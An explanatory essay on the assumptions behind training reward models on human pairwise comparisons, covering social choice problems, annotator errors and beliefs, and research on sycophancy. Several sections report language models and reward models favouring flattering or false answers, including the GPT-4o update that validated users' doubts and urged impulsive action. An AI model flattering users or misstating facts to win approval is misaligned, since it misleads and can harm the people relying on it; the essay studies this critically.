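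Written principles can also shape a model without guiding comparisons. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic has the model write training material based on the constitution. Anthropic also found that training on a small set of conversations in which a model advises people on ethical dilemmas eliminated misbehaviour on one test, where the model faced such dilemmas itself and could act on them.

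Even so, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert considers preference data too rich to replace easily. This is plausible for qualities like tact, which people recognise more easily than they can describe. A rubric for the wedding letter might require an apology and good wishes, but the list of eleven excuses could easily contain both and still be tactless.

Developers can fit the same formula to a language model's comparisons. If the model picks the warm note 75% of the time, the score gap is again 1.10, even if nobody found the note kind or the excuses tiresome. Rawat observes that the preferences behind such scores come from whatever did the labelling rather than from a sample of people. Human reactions may still have influenced the scores earlier, when someone chose which principles to write down, or when annotators compared answers to train the model that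 now does the comparing.

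## What must be true for comparisons to yield a correct score?

A reward model gives every answer a score, whatever comparisons developers fit it to. For the scores to be *correct*, they should at least put answers in the order of their value to people or, where people differ, in the order of their average value. Comparisons yield such scores only if several assumptions hold:

- Each answer to a request has one score, which doesn't change with the alternative.
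- Annotators' errors are random, and how often they occur depends only on the gap between the two scores.
- Annotators can compare any two answers.
- Preferences do not run in circles, as they would if someone preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.
- One set of scores serves all annotators.
- Annotators know what they are comparing.

Developers can use the Bradley-Terry formula without believing all this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss, not because human values are single numbers. But the scores can still be badly wrong if one of the assumptions is.

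### One score and no circles

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact condition for choices to fit the formula. It must be possible to assign each answer a positive number so that the odds of choosing A over B equal A's number divided by B's. The odds for A over B and for B over C then determine the odds for A over C, as with the wedding letters.

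Circular preferences can't meet this condition. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning than the last but a slightly smaller prize. Some participants chose the gamble with the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, because the chances hardly differed, but chose the one with the better chance when they compared the two ends of the series.

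A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such a circle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. That result must depend on how preferences vary, since a group whose members agree has no circle, however large it is.

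Training produces scores anyway, and Pukdee and colleagues show that these are the scores whose predictions come closest to the actual choices on average, with more weight on pairs that annotators compare often. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 75% of the time. If they see all three pairs equally often, the three scores are equal. If they see the first two pairs ten times as often as the third, A scores about 0.81 more than B, and B about 0.81 more than C. The model then predicts that annotators will choose A over C 83% of the time, but they do so 25% of the time.

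A weaker test doesn't depend on the exact formula. If at least half of choices favour A over B, and at least half favour B over C, then the share favouring A over C should be at least as large as the larger of those two shares. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied this test to language models' choices, which failed it more often than chance would explain in every combination of model and dataset. This matters because developers now use language models as judges, but it doesn't show that people's choices fail as often. Giving each answer several scores doesn't solve the problem if the developer then adds them up, because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, a single total still can't represent circular preferences.

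Even a perfect fit does not show that the scores measure value. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula fits automatically if the chosen answers come from one source and the rejected answers come independently from another. A developer could label a strong model's answers "chosen" and a weak model's answers "rejected" without anyone comparing them. An answer that the strong model is four times as likely to write as the weak model would then score ln 4, about 1.39, whatever its merits.

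### Answers that are hard to compare

The formula gives a probability for every pair, so it assumes that any two answers can be ranked or are equally good. Suppose annotators split evenly between a solemn condolence letter and one that tells a funny story about the dead man. The two letters then get the same score. Now someone fixes a clumsy sentence in the solemn letter, and 75% of annotators prefer the corrected version to the original. According to the formula, 75% should also prefer it to the funny letter. But they might still split evenly, because the letters are good in such different ways that a small improvement to one doesn't settle which is better. Philosophers use cases like this to argue that one thing can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good.

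When contractors declined to compare two clips, Christiano and colleagues left that pair out of the training data. This keeps forced choices from distorting the scores, but the reward model still scores both clips, so it cannot leave them unranked.

### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone always votes for the answer they value more, A wins 60 to 40, and the reward model scores A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. But the average value of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the average value of B is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

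More votes would not help, because votes don't show how much anyone cares. If the minority gave B a value of 1 instead of 10, the votes would be the same, but B's average would be 0.4 and A's higher score would be correct. No method could rank A and B correctly in both cases from these votes alone.

Errors can help here, because people make more of them when they care less. If each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority, who prefer A by only 1, choose A about 73% of the time, while the minority almost always choose B.

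| | Share of choices for A | Score of A minus score of B | Average value of A minus average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% favour A, no errors | 60% | +0.41 | −3.4 |
| 60% favour A, with errors | 44% | −0.25 | −3.4 |
| 70% favour A, with errors | 51% | +0.05 | −2.3 |

With errors, B gets the higher score, as it should. But if the majority is 70%, A gets the higher score again, and would even if the minority valued B at a million. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use a similar example in *The Sign Estimator* and explain why this happens. Once a person almost always chooses B, caring more about it hardly changes their choices, so standard training gives too little weight to the strongest preferences.

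Average value may not be the right standard. Using it requires measuring different people's values on one scale, so that one person's 10 really is ten times another's 1. It also gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence, which could be dangerous if they are fanatics. But anyone who prefers a different standard still has to ask which standard the training follows.

### Training as a vote

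In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They proved that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. An old voting rule of the same name produces the same ranking.

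With only two answers, this is majority rule. With more, an answer can beat every other one head-to-head and still not get the highest score, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Suppose we add a third answer, C, which everyone thinks is slightly worse than B. The majority now ranks the answers A-B-C and the minority ranks them B-C-A. A still beats each of the others 60 to 40, so it averages 60%. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score.

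By the standard of average value this is an improvement, but only by luck. If we had added a slightly worse version of A instead, A would have gained. So the ranking of two answers can depend on what else the developers put on the list.

The majority can also get A back to the top by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, the averages change as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 60% | 70% | 20% |
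| The majority claims to prefer C to B | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a recent method that reduces this incentive by taking a median of separately fitted scores, so exaggeration has less effect.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that trains an assistant to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' comparisons makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the few who need it.

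Rawat describes a result that Ge and colleagues proved in 2024. If a reward model has to calculate each score as a weighted sum of an answer's features, standard training can make it rank one answer above another that *every* annotator prefers. The Borda count itself never does this when people have consistent rankings. The problem arises because the weighted sum can't produce every set of scores, so fitting some pairs better can mean misranking a pair on which everyone agrees.

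### What would restore the average?

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by average value if people's departures from the average vary in the same way for every answer and are independent between answers. The example of A and B doesn't meet this condition, because people differ by 1 about A and by 10 about B.

Aouad and colleagues need only a weaker assumption, that departures from the average are symmetric. If so, people will usually choose whichever of two answers has the higher average value, so the method fits scores to agree with as many choices as possible instead of matching the percentages. In a simulation with artificial annotators modelled on real people, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method wouldn't help with A and B, where the majority's preference is mild and the minority's is very strong.

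Developers could also ask annotators to rank three or more answers at a time. When 60% of choices favor answer A over answer B, the annotators might be two groups with firm, opposite preferences or a single group whose members each choose A 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise comparisons can't reveal which types of annotator there are, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed.

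Another approach is to detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In their dataset, some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the models weren't told which criterion had been used. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of requests written to trick a language model into harmful behaviour. One version of the new method, which judged answers by the low end of their range, did so for 13%. It was slightly worse at predicting which answers people found helpful (66% correct, compared with 68%).

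Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average value training can lose in the worst case. They call this *distortion*, the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained model achieves. Values run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability *k*, so that someone who gives one answer 1 and another 0 picks the better one with odds of exp(k) to 1. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

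(k / 2) × (exp(k) + 1) / (exp(k) − 1)

If k is 1, people pick the better answer in such a pair 73% of the time, and the limit is about 1.08. If k is 5, they pick it 99% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee much more than 40% of the best average value. More reliable choices make the problem worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons, instead of fitting scores. Standard training can do about twice as badly when k is large, and far worse when developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the most extreme losses to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers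 the model tended to give before training. Without this mismatch, a version of standard training that limits extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This suggests that differences between annotators make standard training worse but do not usually ruin it.

The loss can be smaller if different people get different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that gives each of several overlapping groups its own distortion guarantee. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. With their method, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. But the developer must know which groups a user belongs to, and the method helps most when a group's members want similar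 things.

### Telling goals from errors

Even with a single annotator, we need to know which choices are errors. Random errors cancel out over many comparisons, but systematic ones don't. If an annotator skims medical answers and usually prefers the more confident one, more of her choices will only give the reward model stronger evidence that she wants confident answers.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a goal combined with a *planner*, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any goal fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, since we can always suppose that the planner ignores the goal and produces the behaviour regardless.

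Their example is a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold and let Bob have it. She calls. She might do this because she wants to win the money, or because she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win a lot.

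| What Alice wants | How she decides | Why she calls |
|---|---|---|
| To win the money | She goes by the odds and ignores Bob's confidence | She thinks she will win |
| Bob to win the money | She goes by Bob's confidence and ignores the odds | She thinks he will win |
| Bob to win the money | She goes by the odds but always does what serves her goal worst | She thinks she will win |

In the first row, Alice makes a mistake if Bob's confidence is good evidence of his hand, and in the second she makes one if it isn't. We might learn more by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. If she then calls only when she has the better hand, the second explanation looks wrong, but the third still fits. It would fit her play in every game, because it reverses both her goal and the way she pursues it.

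The third explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude it by preferring simpler explanations. If we measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, reversing both parts adds hardly any complexity. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as one in which Alice wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation is much longer because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For instance, it would have to include that irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to affect this more for chocolate than for wine.

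We can recover an answer by assuming something about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and stress that we can't derive them from behaviour alone. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out the third explanation of Alice's call, but gives wrong results wherever people usually choose the worse option. Researchers can instead assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. They could also look at how a person reaches a decision. If a program calculated the odds and called when they were good, that would suggest that its goal was to win money. But researchers would still need to know what the parts of the program, or of a brain, represent.

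People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. So their result leaves open that we can know what Alice wants, but this knowledge has to come partly from somewhere other than her behaviour.

### What annotators think the system can do

Annotators' choices also depend on their beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator comparing two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along the edge of a cliff and the other on a longer road far from the cliff. She wants the car to arrive quickly and safely, so she will prefer the cliff road if she thinks the car is an excellent driver and the long road if she thinks it is a poor one. A reward model fitted in the usual way would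 give the cliff road different scores depending on her belief, even though her values are the same. If she overestimates the car, training may teach it to take the cliff road even though it can't drive there safely.

Dandekar and colleagues propose a formula that allows for this. It has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but it uses how good each action would be *if the system then behaved as the annotator expects*. In the simplest setting, they prove that if a false belief makes an annotator wrong by an amount *d* about the long-run value of one action, the trained system's expected total reward falls by at most *d* / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times *d*.

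They also ran a simulation in which a program crossed a small grid with a goal and dangerous cliffs. The program sometimes acted at random, and simulated annotators had different beliefs about how often this would happen. The table gives the average total reward after training.

| Random actions the annotator expected | None in fact | 10% in fact | 30% in fact | 50% in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
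| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns of simulation results, the program did best when the annotator's belief was true. The exception is the 10% column, where an annotator who expected no random actions got better results than one who was right.

To find out whether beliefs affect real people's choices, researchers recruited 259 participants to compare clips of a simulated car. Some first saw a video of the car driving well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks, 146 participants remained, and the researchers randomly removed 8 to leave 46 in each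 group.

Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers also used only answers given with extremely high confidence, so the result may not hold for more hesitant choices. The crash may instead have made people more cautious about driving in general. When asked which skills the car should learn, those who had seen the crash expressed more concern about its safety, but this doesn't completely rule out that explanation.

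Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limitations and showing them how it currently behaves. The clips would have to be representative, because showing only the car's best drives would change people's choices by misleading them.

Annotators may also fail to see what a system has done. *RLHS* (2025) points out that people usually judge an answer by how they expect it to turn out, and that the answer itself can influence this expectation. A shop assistant program that falsely says a camera is waterproof may get a better rating than one that admits it isn't, if customers rate the program before using the camera in water. *RLHS* proposes simulating what would happen next and showing evaluators the outcome before they judge. This improved the results, though the evaluators then depend on the simulation being accurate.

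## Do people's comparisons express what they value?

An annotator who knows exactly what she is comparing may still not care which answer is better. The form requires a choice, so she makes one, and it enters the training data alongside choices that other people feel strongly about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences at all before working out how to combine them. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

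### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds. The examples in this table come from people who scored the same reply more than once on a scale up to 100.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view and answers because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
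| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the task, or the question didn't measure what it should | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, perhaps not yet a settled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection got 63 and 85 |

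The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues hardly correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Later researchers found that answers change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

People who do care may still make up their minds as they answer. Patients' choices can depend on whether they hear that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Such a choice shows some of the considerations that matter to the person, but a different wording might have brought out others.

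Annotators can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If each uses the word consistently, their disagreement can look like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions.

### Asking twice

To tell these cases apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the same question again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the answers, and comparing a person's answers to different questions about the same value. None of these checks would show that two annotators understand "helpful" differently. To find that out, researchers would have to interview the annotators or use statistical tests that compare groups.

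A calculation shows what asking annotators twice can add. Suppose 100 annotators compare a warm note with a list of excuses, and about 75 choose the note. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the note higher than the list by the same amount in each of the following cases.

| What lies behind the 75% | Annotators who switch when asked again |
|---|---|
| 75 firmly prefer the note and 25 firmly prefer the list | 0 |
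| 50 firmly prefer the note and 50 have no preference and pick at random | About 25 |
| Everyone leans towards the note and picks it 75% of the time | About 38 |

Most datasets contain no repeated questions, but Ghafouri and colleagues found some in two sets of ratings. One set, PRISM, had 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical wording and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that genuine preferences are rare among ratings in general.

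In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

Inconsistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just random noise that averages out. They may be right, but the difference in ratings could also be due to the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

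Both datasets consist of scores. Comparisons may be more stable, because a person whose idea of "50" drifts from day to day could still prefer a friendly reply to a rude one every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about questions of harm, politics and emotional support, where annotators often have several considerations and no settled way to weigh them.

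### Agreeable answers and correct ones

A preference could pass all these checks and still favor the worse answer. Researchers have studied this mainly through *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them when they shouldn't.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked whether human comparisons of answers encourage sycophancy. They used a language model to describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the annotator chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour.

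They then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote both correct answers and persuasive, flattering answers that endorsed the mistake. The reward model used to train the chatbot Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

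Those percentages describe a program's scores. Human judges tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder. The judges didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their errors probably show that persuasive falsehoods are hard to spot, not that the judges like agreement.

Agreeing with users is often appropriate, because they are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization* when they used a language model to grade the answers in three sets of human comparisons.

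| Dataset | Who made the comparisons | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak, and much of it appears when the user has said something true. The datasets differ more when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the chosen answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, it was less agreeable 2 points more often. So whether people favour flattery seems to depend a good deal on who they are and what they think they are judging.

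Training can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency. In HH-RLHF, when two answers differed in agreeableness, annotators chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write an agreeable answer or a frank one before training, and the two answers' scores differ only because of this 59% preference. If developers set β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, to 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by (59/41)^10, or about 38, and the model would write it 97% of the time. In practice, scores also reflect many other qualities, some of which favour frankness.

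### What people like about flattering chatbots

People may find agreement more tempting when the subject is their own life. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

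In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in the place of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dilemma. The results were similar. Across the three experiments, people rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher than that of the disapproving ones. But the researchers compared endorsement only with disapproval, so the difference may be due more to people disliking criticism than to their liking flattery.

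In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

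In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, users of the affirming chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did, but they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They probably did like the chatbot, and feeling understood is worth something. A developer would be wrong only to treat their liking it as evidence of better advice or a better life outside the chat.

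Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of one language model given different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for a version without special instructions and 9% for a strongly flattering one. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions and a more mildly flattering one. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one.

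Naveed and Fain did not measure accuracy in the conversations that people rated, and their instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed. People may therefore have disliked its tone rather than its honesty. They also rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable.

There is stronger evidence that people can have too much flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people did tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they hadn't, contrary to what 82% of surveyed experts had predicted.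 Making the chatbot more flattering weakened this effect, and people found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

Ratings may therefore be a better guide when people want help with a decision than when they want to hear that they behaved well. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it four days later.

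The update made several changes, including adding an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the new version did well on automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

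The users' liking and the testers' unease were both reactions, and here the unease was the better guide. The testers had a lot of experience with such models and knew OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. Their unease may have drawn on that experience, much as Railton's lawyer could sense that she was losing the jury. But a single case doesn't show how reliable such feelings are, since testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

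### From what people choose to what is good

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more general objection, based on Hume's point that facts alone never entail that anyone *ought* to do anything. Applied to comparisons, it runs as follows:

1. A record of comparisons is a set of facts about what people chose.
2. Facts about what people chose do not entail anything about what is good without a further premise about value.
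3. So a record of comparisons does not by itself establish which answers are good.

Spizzirri adds that a choice might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system, and that no further data about behaviour could settle which. This seems to confuse the question of why an annotator made a choice with the question of whether the choice was good. Asking her again next week would give some evidence about whether it was a whim, even if Armstrong and Mindermann are right that behaviour alone never fully settles what a person wants. Hume's point applies to the second question, because an answer could still be bad even if an annotator were deeply committed to it and chose it every week.

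Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, think that researchers often skip this step. They read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most relied heavily on preferences and did not define values. The reliance on preferences isn't surprising, because they drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, including those by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues on learning from comparisons, but the missing definitions are harder to excuse.

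In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticized what they call the *preferentist* approach, and Smart and colleagues take up that criticism. According to this approach, preferences adequately represent people's values, being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. The experiments on flattery mainly cast doubt on the first claim. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people most often said they wanted truthfulness from AI. Someone could sincerely give that answer and still give a higher rating to the chatbot that takes their side.

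### Comparisons as evidence

A defender of learning from comparisons can accept Hume's point, because the method needs comparisons only as evidence. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a fact about the mercury, but it is also good evidence of how warm the room is, even though the mercury doesn't know the temperature. Similarly, Maria's indignant face can be evidence of an injustice whether or not her indignation is knowledge of it. Developers can therefore use people's reactions without taking a side between Mulligan and his opponents.

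An annotator's choice is evidence that an answer is better only if the annotator is more likely to choose that answer when it is better. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, and an annotator picks A.

| How often she picks the better answer | Odds that A is better, once she has picked it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 |

In the last case, her choice is evidence *against* A.

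An annotator can do well overall and still fail badly on one kind of conversation. Suppose users are right in 90 of 100 conversations, so the better answer agrees with them, and wrong in the other 10, so the better answer corrects them. An annotator who always picks the agreeable answer is right 90% of the time. She looks more reliable than a careful colleague who is right 85% of the time on both kinds of conversation. But she is wrong in all 10 conversations where the user is wrong, and a chatbot trained on her choices would learn to agree with everyone.

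The defender's reply therefore works only if people's reactions are linked to value for these annotators, questions and conditions. The link might hold when well-rested people compare two summaries of an article they have read, but fail when the same people have just heard that they were right to shout at their sister.

As with Maria's indignation, the link is hard to test without an independent record of what is kind or fair. Researchers can instead compare people's reactions with those of experts, of Reddit users, or of the same people three weeks later. This is most useful when the second set of reactions comes from people who are better informed or have less reason to want a particular answer.

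Spizzirri considers a similar reply, in which researchers assume a framework for values and use data to fill in the details. Spizzirri answers that the framework is itself a commitment about value. For example, researchers who give each outcome a single score assume that liberty, mercy and loyalty can all go on one scale, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied. Spizzirri is right that the method requires such commitments, but so does any other attempt to find out what is good. The objection therefore gives developers a reason to state and defend their assumptions, but not to stop using comparisons.

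A developer who only wants to predict which answers people will like doesn't need to assume any link between liking and value. The scores then measure popularity, so a high score is no reason to think an answer is good for the person who receives it.

### Reasons and written principles

We can learn more from a choice by asking the person for a reason. Without the reasons Ibrahim and colleagues collected, we could easily have taken people's choice of the affirming chatbot as praise for its advice. Reasons can also show that two annotators mean different things by "helpful". But a person who says "it was kinder" is reporting another reaction, and people sometimes sincerely explain choices they never made, as in the experiments with swapped photographs.

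Developers can also write down principles and train a model to follow them. Unlike a count of thumbs-up ratings, a principle can require the model to correct users who would rather hear agreement. Other people can read the principle and argue with it, and its author can think it through calmly, without a chatbot agreeing with them.

The principles still depend on human reactions at several points. People have to choose them, usually because they seem right on reflection, and decide how they apply. Spizzirri points out that "Be helpful and harmless" only states a conflict between two aims, without specifying which matters more in a particular case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from written principles but teaches its models to apply them partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The April update flattered people even though OpenAI's principles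 discouraged flattery.

Well-meant principles can also encourage flattery without any ratings from users. From 3,602 values derived from a study of real conversations with AI, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 that they expected to make an automatic judge favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small language model using grading rubrics based on these values. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised a value than when they played it down. Because the researchers chose the values for this expected effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, the experiment doesn't show that well-meant principles usually encourage flattery.

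Few people would object to the principle that a chatbot should be supportive. But suppose a man writes that he kept a friend waiting for an hour out of spite, and the chatbot replies that he was right to protect his time. Someone has to read that reply and see how it strikes them to decide whether it is supportive or merely spineless.
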